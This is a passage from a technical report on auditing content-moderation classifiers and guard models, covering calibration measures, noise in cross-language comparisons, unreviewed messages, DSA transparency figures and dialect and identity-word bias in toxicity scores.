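| 0.95 | 1 | +0.05 | −0.80 |

The total falls from 0.70 to −0.85, a change of 1.55, so the ECCE is 0.155. The fall occurs over the six messages scored from 0.30 to 0.90. Their scores add up to 3.55, but only two of the messages are harmful, so the scores in that range are too high.

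Guy and colleagues recommend ECCE over ECE because ECCE needs far less data to detect a given error and has no settings to choose. One of them, Mark Tygert, introduced ECCE. Its weakness is that errors in opposite directions at neighbouring scores partly cancel in the running total.

### The size of an error and the evidence for it

An ECCE of 0.155 is large, but ten messages can't show whether it is real. To judge that, Tax and colleagues divide it by the standard deviation that chance would produce if the scores were calibrated:

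$$\sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n}s_k(1-s_k)}.$$

Here σ is 0.121, so the error is 1.3σ. For a calibrated classifier tested on many messages, the ECCE averages about 1.6σ, because it measures the worst stretch. The ten messages therefore give no evidence of miscalibration. If 10,000 messages showed the same pattern, the ECCE would still be 0.155, but that would be 40σ, too large to plausibly be due to chance.

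The two scales measure different things, so a group can have a high value on one and a low value on the other. Tax and colleagues give the example of two classifiers with the same ECCE of 0.05, which is 20σ for one and 2σ for the other. The errors look equally large, but only the 20σ result is statistically significant.

A group's overall calibration error can also be small even when its scores near the blocking threshold are badly wrong. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 messages in one language score 0.01 and are harmful at exactly that rate. The other 100 score 0.9, but only 50 of them are harmful. Both the ECE and the ECCE are 0.004, which looks excellent, although the evidence of miscalibration is 3.9σ. If the classifier blocks messages that score 0.9 or higher, half of its blocks in that language are wrong, compared with the one in ten expected from the scores. Most real traffic is harmless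 and scores low, so an average over all of it mostly reflects those low scores, and an auditor should measure calibration near the threshold separately.

### Finding the worst-calibrated group

With many groups to check, Guy and colleagues compute the ECCE of each, divide it by that group's own σ, and take the largest result:

$$\mathrm{MCE} = \max_{g}\frac{\mathrm{ECCE}_g}{\sigma_g}.$$

Tax and colleagues use this form of the multicalibration error. Guy and colleagues also multiply it by the σ of the whole population, which puts the result on the same 0-to-1 scale as an ordinary ECCE. The groups may overlap, and the whole population counts as one of them.

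In the earlier example, 10,000 messages all scored 0.7, and 72% of those in dialect A and 52% of those in dialect B were harmful. When equal scores are treated as one block, the overall ECCE is 0, but it is 0.02 (4.1σ) in dialect A and 0.18 (12.4σ) in dialect B. The multicalibration error is therefore 12.4σ, or 0.057 on the population's scale. If dialect B supplied only 25 messages, 13 of them harmful, the same error of 0.18 would be 2σ. About one calibrated group in twenty would show an error at least that large by chance, so an auditor who checks twenty calibrated groups should expect to find one.

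Without the division by σ, the smallest groups dominate the result. Guy and colleagues tested this by predicting which of 134,094 Californian households in census data owned a tablet computer, then checking calibration in up to 1,000 randomly generated subgroups. Recalibration cut the overall ECCE from 0.057 to 0.004, about what chance alone would produce. Yet the largest undivided ECCE among the subgroups rose from 0.41 to 0.53, because it came from tiny groups in which chance alone would produce about 0.2. The properly scaled figure fell from 0.057 to 0.017, which is still about 6σ, so at least one subgroup remained miscalibrated after the overall error had fallen to about chance level.

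The scaling gives less weight to errors in minority groups. A group of 100 messages needs an error ten times as large as a group of 10,000 to reach the same σ. Guy and colleagues acknowledge that when overall calibration is poor, their measure mostly reflects that and is not very sensitive to errors in small groups. A low multicalibration error can mean that the classifier is well calibrated for every group, or that the poorly calibrated groups have too few labels for the problem to be detected. Publishing each group's ECCE, σ and number of messages would let readers tell these cases apart.

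### Gaps between languages

Comparisons of error rates are subject to the same noise. Auditors often report the gap between the languages with the lowest and highest error rates. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages with an identical true error rate of 10% and 100 test cases each. Chance alone produced an average gap of 9.2 percentage points. Each language's observed rate has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the highest and lowest of ten such rates typically lie about three standard deviations apart.

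In the simulations of Sabadin and colleagues, the average gap that chance produces, in percentage points, grows with the number of languages and shrinks slowly as cases are added:

| Languages compared | 50 cases each | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
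| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

The usual way to put a margin of error on such a gap is the bootstrap, which redraws the test cases many times with replacement and records how the result varies. It fails here because a maximum minus a minimum can't be negative, and redrawing adds more noise to a gap that noise has already inflated. In the simulations, the nominal 95% interval never included the true gap when that gap was zero, and included it in only 64–76% of runs when it was 10 points.

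Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead. The auditor pools the results from all languages, reassigns them at random so that each language keeps its original number of cases, and computes the gap, repeating this thousands of times. The shuffled gaps show the range to expect from that test set if the classifier served all languages equally well. The auditor reports the observed gap, how far it exceeds the average shuffled gap, and the share of shuffles that produced a gap at least as large. The auditor should also report each language's error rate with its own interval and number of cases, especially for the worst-served language.

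Comparing the gap between groups with the gap expected by chance can change the conclusion. In the researchers' test of eleven languages, one guard model's false-positive rates differed by up to 11.2 points, slightly less than the 11.6 expected by chance. The chance figure is high partly because many test cases came from the same sentence templates and tend to succeed or fail together. The shuffle has to keep cases from the same template together, otherwise it underestimates the noise.

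To test calibration with this method, an auditor should shuffle labels only among messages with similar scores, because shuffling them freely across languages would separate them from their scores. The restricted shuffle tests whether the languages differ at the same score. It can't detect an error that all of them share, so the auditor still needs each language's ECCE.

If a classifier's error rate is 20% in one language and 10% in the others, a test needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the gap is 5 points instead of 10, it needs about 800. Harmless and harmful cases each need to reach these numbers separately, for each type of harm. Testing the European Union's 24 official languages with 200 harmless and 200 harmful cases per language would take 9,600 cases for a single type of harm.

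As Sabadin and colleagues note, Kristian Lum and two co-authors showed in 2022 that many measures of disparity are biased when computed from group estimates, most severely when some groups are small. Their corrected estimate of how much performance varies across groups subtracts the variation that sampling noise adds. In the ten-language simulation, the observed rates have a variance of about 9 squared points, all of it from sampling noise. The corrected figure uses every language, so it depends less on two extreme results, but it doesn't identify which groups are badly served.

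### Messages that nobody reviewed

All of these measures require knowing which messages were harmful. In practice, reviewers mostly see messages that a classifier or a user flagged. Their verdicts show how many flags were right, but not how many harmful messages were missed.

Suppose a system flags 300 of 10,000 messages in one language, and reviewers, who see only the flagged messages, confirm that 240 are harmful. Their records aren't enough to calculate the system's miss rate, which also depends on how many of the 9,700 unflagged messages are harmful. If 1% are, the system missed 97 harmful messages, a miss rate of 29%. If 5% are, it missed 485, a miss rate of 67%.

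The only dependable remedy is to label a large random sample of the messages that passed. If reviewers check 200 of the 9,700 and find two harmful ones, the 95% interval for the rate of harm runs from 0.3% to 3.6%, and the miss rate could be anywhere from 10% to 59%. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold makes better use of reviewers' time, provided that each labeled message is weighted by the number of messages it represents. If reviewers label one in ten messages from one score range and one in a hundred from another, each labeled message counts as ten in the first range and as a hundred in the second. Such weights can be used in the ECCE formula of Guy and colleagues.

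User complaints are a poor way to check calibration. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 1.94 million complaints in six months from people who had reported non-advertising content and disputed the outcome, after which Facebook removed 190,252 items. These were real misses, but they include only content that somebody noticed, reported and pursued. A child who is asked to keep a secret may do none of those things. Reported messages are also likely to be more harmful than unreported ones with the same score, so using them to check low scores would make those scores look too low.

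Appeals have a similar bias in the other direction, since they cover only blocks that users contested. In the EU, platforms reversed their decisions in 30% of 165 million internal appeals over two years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*. The 30% is not an estimate of the share of all removals that were wrong.

### Partial labels and uncertain groups

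Weak labels offer a partial way around missing reviews. Futami and Ishida show how to estimate multicalibration error from a set of confirmed harmful messages and a set of unlabelled ones, if the overall base rate is known. Their formula for a group $c$ and a score range $w$, each equal to 1 for messages inside it and 0 outside, is

$$\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[\,c\,w\,] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\,c\,w\,S\,],$$

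where $\pi$ is the base rate. The first term is the amount of harm that falls in the group and range, and the second is the amount the scores predict there.

For example, suppose 2% of all messages are harmful, and 3% of the confirmed harmful ones are in one dialect and score between 0.7 and 0.8. These messages make up 0.06% of all traffic. If 0.1% of all traffic is in that dialect and score range, 60% of the messages there are harmful. An average score of 0.75 is therefore too high by 0.15, and the auditor can find this without labelling any ordinary traffic.

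Ryuichi Kiryo and others had earlier estimated binned expected calibration error (ECE) from weak labels, but not group by group. Futami and Ishida extend this to many overlapping groups and prove that the extra data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. In their experiments, estimates from weak labels could track those from full labels.

Moderation data often violates two of the method's assumptions. The first is that the base rate is correct. If it were 2.5% instead of 2% in the example, the rate of harm would be 75% and the scores would match it exactly. The second is that the confirmed cases are a random sample of all harmful messages. Cases from a review queue come mostly from above the threshold, so the method would estimate almost no harm below it and make the low scores look too high. A random sample of passed messages is still needed, though a modest one could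 help estimate the base rate and check how representative the confirmed cases are.

Group membership can also be uncertain, because software that detects dialects or languages makes mistakes. These mistakes usually make groups look more alike. Suppose scores are 0.18 too high in dialect B and 0.02 too low in dialect A, and a fifth of the messages a detector assigns to B are really in A. The measured calibration error for B is then 0.8 × 0.18 − 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.14. If fluent speakers check a sample to find how often the detector mistakes each dialect for the other, an auditor can solve two equations to recover the actual calibration error in each dialect.

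That correction works only if the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, and often they are related. A detector may recognise only messages with many dialect features. If those messages also have the most inflated scores, the audit exaggerates the problem for the dialect as a whole. Short posts, mixed-language posts and Hindi in Latin letters are hard for both the detector and the classifier. If the detector labels such posts as English, the classifier's errors on them are counted in a very large group, where they are hard to notice. A hand-labelled sample should therefore include messages that the detector assigned to other groups.

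### Accuracy by language under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to publish some of these figures. Article 15 requires online services to report on their moderation at least once a year, and the European Commission lists the accuracy and error rate of automated systems among the required contents. Article 42 requires very large platforms, those with more than 45 million users in the EU, to report twice a year and give indicators of accuracy for each official EU language. Neither article requires a measure of calibration.

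The first reports in a common format cover the second half of 2025 and were due in February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit and Roblox to the list of very large platforms and ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The rule on languages applies to platforms, so it does not cover ChatGPT.

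*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the new reports of eight platforms. The table gives the overall figures the companies reported for automated moderation. Precision is another name for PPV, the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is 1 minus the miss rate. The fifth column is calculated from the other three figures.

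| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share harmful | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% or less | 24 languages |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% | 24 languages |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% | 22 languages |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% | none |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | over 100% | by country |
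| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% | by country |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% | 7 languages |
| YouTube | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | about 1% | by country |

Only four of the eight gave figures by language, and according to a later passage in the same paper, LinkedIn reported by country. Snapchat used country as a proxy, explaining that it does not generally track the language of content. Country figures hide Russian speakers in Latvia, for instance, and combine German speakers in Italy with Italian speakers.

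High accuracy means little when almost all items are harmless. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100%, although its systems missed 48% of harmful items. YouTube's is 98.9%, the same as a system that flagged nothing would achieve on that data.

The share of harmful items in a test sample can be calculated from a system's accuracy, precision and recall. For each harmful item, the system makes on average $1-\text{recall}$ misses and $\text{recall}\times(1-\text{precision})/\text{precision}$ false flags. Dividing the overall error rate, $1-\text{accuracy}$, by their sum gives the harmful share. For TikTok it is 0.082/0.085, or 96%. A sample of ordinary videos would not be 96% harmful, so TikTok either tested its systems mainly on material already under suspicion or averaged the three figures over different samples. Snapchat's figures cannot all come from one sample. A recall of 0.94 on suspected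 material leaves out the harm that nobody suspected, so it is not comparable with Facebook's 0.52.

Facebook's earlier report, for the first half of 2025, instead used the share of automatically removed items that Facebook later restored. This share ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with 10.7% in English and 23.1% in Italian. Meta warns that some restored items were not errors and that Facebook does not restore every item removed in error. The overall rate for Facebook and Instagram was 4.1%, lower than the rate for any language on Facebook, so the figures must cover different sets of removals.

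A high restoration rate may mean more wrongful removals, or more appeals and better review. Facebook and Instagram had 343 reviewers for Italian, one for Maltese and none for Irish, which had a restoration rate of only 6.3%. The language table also omits the number of removals, so readers can't calculate how uncertain each rate is. If the Maltese rate came from 20 restorations among 81 removals, the 95% confidence interval would run from 17% to 35%.

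Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives more recent global averages for precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Precision could be much lower in a small language without this showing in the averages.

Precision by language could reveal some miscalibration if platforms also published their thresholds. If a system flags every message that scores 0.9 or more and its scores are calibrated in every language, at least 90% of the flags in each language should be correct. A precision of 75% in one language would then mean that its scores are too high, provided the sample was large enough. A precision above 90% would not show that the scores are calibrated. For example, two languages could both have a precision of 92%, but if flagged messages averaged 0.92 in the first and 0.98 in the second, the second language's scores would be too high.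 To detect that difference, outsiders would need the average score and the observed rate of harm in several score ranges for each language, including ranges below the threshold.

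## How dialect and identity words come to raise a harm score

Researchers have traced many inflated scores for English text to how people chose and labelled the training examples. Most of this work concerns identity words, such as "gay" and "Muslim", and African American English.

### Choosing the texts

Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, estimate that no more than 3% of Twitter content is harmful. Annotators, the people who label training examples, would find little harm in a random sample, so researchers usually collect posts that contain suspicious words.

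One widely used collection, published in 2017, began with tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate-speech vocabulary. Annotators labelled 83% of its 24,783 tweets offensive or hateful, according to counts in Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. Davidson, who helped build the collection, reports with Bhattacharya and Weber in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) that the search also brought in too much African American English, because some listed words common among its speakers appeared on Twitter more often than the other listed words. The training data therefore includes plenty of the dialect, but mostly in tweets selected because they contained a listed word.

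In another collection, from 2016, a single user wrote 99% of the tweets labelled racist, and two users wrote 70% of those labelled sexist. Subject matter can also link a dialect to abuse labels. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, found that some topics in a large set of labelled tweets were disproportionately associated with African American English and disproportionately labelled abusive.

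### Identity words

Jigsaw, a Google unit, trained an early toxicity classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Annotators had marked a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make a reader likely to leave the discussion. The first versions gave high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains these scores using word counts. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from those counts and the share of toxic comments in the paper's test sample, 9.6%.

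| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Comments with the word that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | about 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | about 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | about 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | about 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | about 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | about 6% |

If a classifier's only information about a Wikipedia comment were that it contained "gay", its calibrated score would be 0.58. That score is right on average for such comments but far too high for "I am a gay man". To do better, the classifier has to learn from the surrounding words, and it had few harmless examples to learn from. The score would also be wrong on average on a site where people mostly use the word to describe themselves. If 5% of the comments with "gay" on that site are toxic, 0.58 is more than ten times too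 high.

Dixon and colleagues tested the effect of identity terms directly by putting them into sentence templates, such as "I am a … person, ask me anything" and "I hate all …". This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. False-positive rates varied widely between terms. Adding 4,620 harmless passages containing the worst-affected terms to the training data reduced the differences, but adding 4,620 random passages did not. This is good evidence that the shortage of harmless examples caused much of the problem, although the template sentences are artificial and don't show how often real users are affected.

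AUC, which measures ranking, can miss this kind of error when it is computed separately for each word. Dixon and colleagues simulated a classifier that scored all comments containing one word too high, whether toxic or harmless. The AUC was 0.93 among comments with that word and among comments with each of two other words. It fell to 0.79 when they pooled the comments for all three words, because some harmless comments with the first word scored higher than toxic comments with the others.

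The clearest way to isolate an identity word's effect on the score is to change only that word. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) reports that toxicity classifiers labelled "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" nontoxic.

### African American English

Dialect can raise a score even when a message names no group. Sap, Card and colleagues studied the 2017 Hatebase collection and a second one of about 100,000 tweets. They used software to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English or in "white-aligned" English, which the software associates with mostly white neighbourhoods. Tweets rated more likely to be in African American English were more often labelled "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the second (0.35).

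They then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets it had not seen:

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First collection: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| First collection: wrongly called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second collection: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Second collection: wrongly called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first classifier was more accurate on African American English, even though it wrongly flagged 46.3% of the tweets that annotators had not labeled offensive. This was possible only because there were very few such tweets. The classifier's total error rate on the dialect was 5.7%, so at most 12% of the dialect's test tweets lacked the "offensive" label (0.057 ÷ 0.463) and at least 88% had it. With a base rate that high, a calibrated classifier would also flag most of the dialect's tweets, so the 46.3% does not by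 itself show that the scores departed from the labels. The scores may have followed the labels faithfully, which would be more worrying.

The classifiers carried the pattern over to tweets outside the training collections. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a simple classifier on each of five collections and ran it on tweets from two groups of users, one writing mostly in African American English and the other mostly in white-aligned English. Different kinds of people had labelled the five collections, but the gaps mostly ran the same way:

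| Who labelled the training tweets | Category | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers in the United States | offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Crowdworkers, 48% of them in Venezuela | abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Researchers | harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Researchers, with an outside reviewer | sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |

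Nobody had labelled these new tweets for harm, so some of the difference could reflect a real difference in harm. To partly control for this, Davidson and colleagues also compared only tweets containing the same offensive word. Most gaps shrank and a few reversed. But among tweets with one common insult for women, the second classifier in the table flagged 7.4% of the African American English tweets as hateful, compared with 2.7% of the white-aligned English tweets.

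The size of the gap also depends on how researchers define the group. The doubled rate of "offensive" labels mentioned earlier is for tweets written in the dialect. When Sap and colleagues grouped tweets by author instead, their first classifier was only 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive.

The same study tested Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Jigsaw that the *New York Times* and other news sites have used to moderate comments. In 2018 it scored "I saw him yesterday" at 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 0.95, although in African American English "his ass" can simply mean "him". The correlation between Perspective's score and the dialect was 0.45 in the second collection but only 0.06 in 100,000 random tweets. Audits of tweets selected by keyword therefore probably exaggerate how much the dialect raises scores in ordinary traffic, though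 many messages can still be badly misjudged even when the average effect is small.

### Who does the labelling

Would annotators label the dialect differently if they recognised it? Sap, Card and colleagues gave 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of online workers and collected five judgements of each tweet from each group. One group saw only the text. Another saw the tweet's likely dialect, and the third saw the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, the answers were:

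| What annotators saw | "Yes, it could offend someone" | "Yes, it offends me" |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Telling annotators the likely dialect cut "yes" answers about offence to others by more than a fifth. It had no statistically significant effect on whether they were offended themselves, whereas telling them the likely race did. But the instructions for the groups told the dialect or race also said that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and gave examples, so part of the drop may have come from annotators following a hint or not wanting to seem prejudiced. The experiment shows that labels depend heavily on what annotators know, but not which set of labels is right.

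Annotators' beliefs also affect their ratings. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 short posts and then measured their attitudes with questionnaires. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. People who believed more strongly that hate speech causes harm rated those posts as more racist, with a correlation of 0.53. Conservatives and people with high scores for racist beliefs were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic.

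Labels from these same annotators could make a classifier both too harsh on the dialect and too lenient on abuse of the people who speak it. This is one possible cause of the overlap between over-blocking and missed harm that Sabadin and colleagues describe. A second experiment, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, was closer to an ordinary labelling job. It found weaker links, in the same direction, between annotators' beliefs and their ratings of anti-Black posts. Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts matched the ratings of annotators with high racist-belief scores more closely than those of other annotators.

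The largest of these surveys covered toxicity in general. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, recruited 17,280 people in the United States, who rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Five people rated each comment, and all five agreed on only 15% of them. The table shows how the odds of calling a random comment toxic changed with one characteristic when the others stayed the same:

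| Characteristic | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | religion not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | has not | 1.48 |
| Parent | not a parent | 1.33 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | not a minority | 1.13 |
| Has witnessed toxic content | has not | 0.78 |

Neither gender nor being conservative rather than liberal made a significant difference. In the study of 641 annotators, liberals and conservatives differed on anti-Black posts and African American English, so a survey that averages over random comments could easily miss that difference.

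Kumar and colleagues also compared the ratings with Perspective's scores. They had chosen comments from every range of scores, so their figures amount to a calibration check:

| Perspective score | Comments rated toxic |
|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 7% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 15% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 24% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 37% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 51% |

The scores ranked comments sensibly but were far too high as probabilities when a comment counted as toxic only if its median rating was "moderately toxic" or worse. Including "slightly toxic" comments would have raised every measured rate of toxicity, so part of the apparent miscalibration comes from the researchers' choice of threshold.

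They also read the 200 comments on which Perspective and the raters differed most. Of the comments Perspective scored higher than the raters did, 82% contained swearing that didn't bother the raters, such as "holy shit, you are perfect!", which Perspective scored 0.83. Of the comments it scored lower, the largest category, at 39%, was attacks on minorities, women and LGBTQ+ people.

### Recent audits

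Newer audits still find inflated scores for African American English, but the evidence is weaker than their headlines suggest. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) tested Perspective, two versions of the open toxicity classifier Detoxify, and three tools that measure positive or negative sentiment. They counted expressions from a dictionary of African American English in tweets, YouTube film reviews and recorded interviews. The top fifth of tweets without these expressions scored about 0.25 or higher on Perspective, compared with about 0.55 or higher for the top fifth of tweets with at least one.

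Perspective's scores rose with the number of these expressions in all three settings, even after Resende and colleagues adjusted for swearing and grammar. A version of Detoxify trained to reduce bias showed a significant effect on YouTube and in the interviews, but not on Twitter. The dictionary count is a doubtful measure of dialect, because white speakers from Ohio used the listed expressions in the interviews about as often per sentence as African American speakers did. The list must therefore include many phrases in general use, and the interview result is better evidence of how the tools treat certain phrases than of how they treat the dialect's speakers.

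In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, an older open classifier, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The African American English tweets had an average toxicity score of 0.279, compared with 0.148 for the standard English tweets, and an average "identity hate" score of 0.046, compared with 0.005. The median toxicity score for African American English was only about 0.05, so most of its tweets scored low and a high-scoring minority raised the average. Ghimire calculated false-positive rates by assuming that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, but acknowledges that some may not have been. The study therefore shows that scores differ between the two varieties, but not how far either set of scores departs from the real rate of harm.

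The 2019 audits, Ghimire's and the Twitter part of the 2024 audit all identify the dialect with software or data from a single 2016 project, so an error in that project's detector could affect all of them.

The results of even a sound audit may not apply to the next version of a classifier. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained language models several times to detect toxic text, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the model's starting state. The classifiers were about equally accurate overall, but their labels conflicted on 34% of the statements in a large dataset. The figure was 38% for statements about race and 20% for misogynistic or misandrist ones.

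None of these studies tested a guard model on African American English or any other English dialect, such as Indian or Nigerian English. Guard models are built from larger language models and trained on different data, so their errors could be smaller than those measured for Perspective and toxic-bert, larger, or of a different kind. A company that relies on a guard model would need to run its own test.

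Perspective API will shut down after 31 December 2026, with no direct help for users moving to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers will then be unable to rerun the audits. The old results were already difficult to compare because Jigsaw updated the model without publishing version numbers. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, along with the field's dependence on one company's definition of toxicity.

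### Calibrated to the wrong labels

Suppose that annotators who don't speak a dialect label 30% of its messages harmful, while its own speakers label 15% harmful. A company trains a classifier on the annotators' labels, and it gives 1,000 of the dialect's messages these scores:

| Score | Messages | Harmful according to annotators | Harmful according to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 700 | 70 (10%) | 20 (3%) |
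| 0.7 | 200 | 140 (70%) | 50 (25%) |
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 (90%) | 80 (80%) |
| All | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 150 (15%) |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated against the annotators' labels, with an ECE of 0, so recalibrating it on more of the same labels would change nothing. With a threshold of 0.5, the system blocks 300 messages. The annotators consider 70 of those blocks wrong, while the speakers consider 170 wrong. The false-positive rate is 10% by the annotators' labels and 20% by the speakers'.

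Measured against the speakers' labels, the ECE is 0.15. No scores calibrated to the annotators' labels could have a lower ECE, because they must average 0.30. ECE can never be less than the difference between the average score and the base rate, and that difference is 0.15 for the speakers' labels.

The error at each score depends on how the two sets of labels disagree. Let $Y$ be 1 if the annotators call a message harmful, and $Y^*$ be 1 if the speakers do. If the scores are calibrated to $Y$, then

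$$p - P(Y^*=1 \mid S=p) = P(Y=1, Y^*=0 \mid S=p) - P(Y=0, Y^*=1 \mid S=p).$$

The score is too high by the share of messages that only the annotators call harmful, minus the share that only the speakers call harmful. Prejudice can cause this imbalance, but so can carelessness. If 15% of messages are harmful and annotators mislabel a random 10% of all messages, they will label 22% harmful (0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.1), because there are many more harmless messages than harmful ones to mislabel. Annotators who struggle with a dialect will probably make more of these mistakes, and so overrate the harm in messages written in it, even if they have no hostility towards its speakers.

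If the company instead recalibrates the scores to the speakers' labels, they become about 0.03, 0.25 and 0.80, and the same threshold blocks only the top 100 messages. Wrongful blocks fall from 170 to 20, but the number of missed messages that the speakers themselves call harmful rises from 20 to 70. Total errors fall from 190 to 90, which is an improvement if both kinds are equally bad. The company can use the speakers' labels to estimate how many errors of each kind a threshold will produce, but it still has to decide how bad each kind is. If it considers a missed harm more than three times as bad as a wrongful block, its threshold should be below 0.25, and it should keep blocking the middle group.

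The 30% and 15% figures are invented. None of the studies above had a panel of dialect speakers relabel a random sample of ordinary messages, so the real gap is unknown. If fluent speakers relabelled 200 messages, that would be enough to clearly distinguish a gap this large from chance, but estimating the right correction at each score would take many more.

### Whose labels count

Speakers' labels are contestable too, because members of a community disagree about what is harmful. Kumar and colleagues found that demographic groups are a poor guide to what individuals object to. They adjusted Perspective's threshold to match which comments people wanted to see. A separate threshold for each racial group was no more accurate than one threshold for everybody, while a separate threshold for each person raised accuracy from 0.37 to 0.68. They fitted each personal threshold to only about 20 ratings,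 which probably inflates that result, but the difference is still large.

Choosing annotators for their politics or their experience of discrimination doesn't solve the problem either. In the five-collection comparison, the classifier trained on activists' labels classified African American English as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned English. Consulting different communities can push scores in opposite directions, because speakers of a dialect may call fewer of its messages harmful than outsiders do, while LGBTQ+ people call more comments toxic than others do. If 20% of other readers would call a comment toxic, an odds ratio of 1.64 implies that about 29% of LGBTQ+ readers would. A panel of dialect speakers could also outvote the people whom a message insults, who may belong to the same community.

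Some of the disagreement can be settled, however, because it is about what a message means. An annotator who doesn't know that "his ass" can mean "him" has misread the sentence, whatever anyone thinks about swearing. Fluent speakers should have the final say on such questions, but fluency doesn't settle disputes about values, such as whether a reclaimed slur is acceptable on a news site.

Whether a word is harmful can also depend on who writes it. Davidson and colleagues discuss a spelling of the n-word that African Americans typically use harmlessly, and ask what a platform should do when a white user directs it at a Black user. In their data, the spelling appeared in about 2.25% of 1.1 million tweets in African American English and 0.15% of 14.5 million white-aligned tweets, or roughly 25,000 and 22,000 tweets. If annotators know who wrote a message but the classifier doesn't, even a calibrated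 score can only average over the two groups of authors, unless the rest of the text indicates which group the author belongs to.

A designer decides what the score predicts by choosing whose judgements to use as reference labels. A score calibrated to general readers' judgements predicts whether they would object, and blocking posts based on it lets people unfamiliar with a dialect limit what its speakers can say to one another. If the score is calibrated to the speakers' judgements instead, some posts that outsiders report will stay up. The designer also has to use the same standard for training, setting thresholds and auditing, or the audit will show miscalibration that only reflects a change of judges.

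If every community defined harm for itself, a score of 0.7 would also reflect one panel's standard in one dialect and another panel's in the next, so a single threshold would no longer treat equally harmful messages alike. Communities with stricter panels would have more of their posts removed. It would be better to have one written rule for everyone and let annotators fluent in the dialect decide whether each message breaks it. The company would still have to write that rule, and a rule against all profanity would block much harmless African American English even if the annotators understood every word.

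## Whether guard models' scores are probabilities

A guard model's score comes from the probabilities it assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe", and only testing can show whether the score matches how often content with that score is harmful.

### From two words to a score

Before a language model writes a word, it computes a raw value, or logit, for every word it could write next. To score a text, software takes the guard model's values for "unsafe" and "safe" at the point where the verdict comes, ignores the rest, and rescales the two so that they add up to one:

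$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}+e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}.$$

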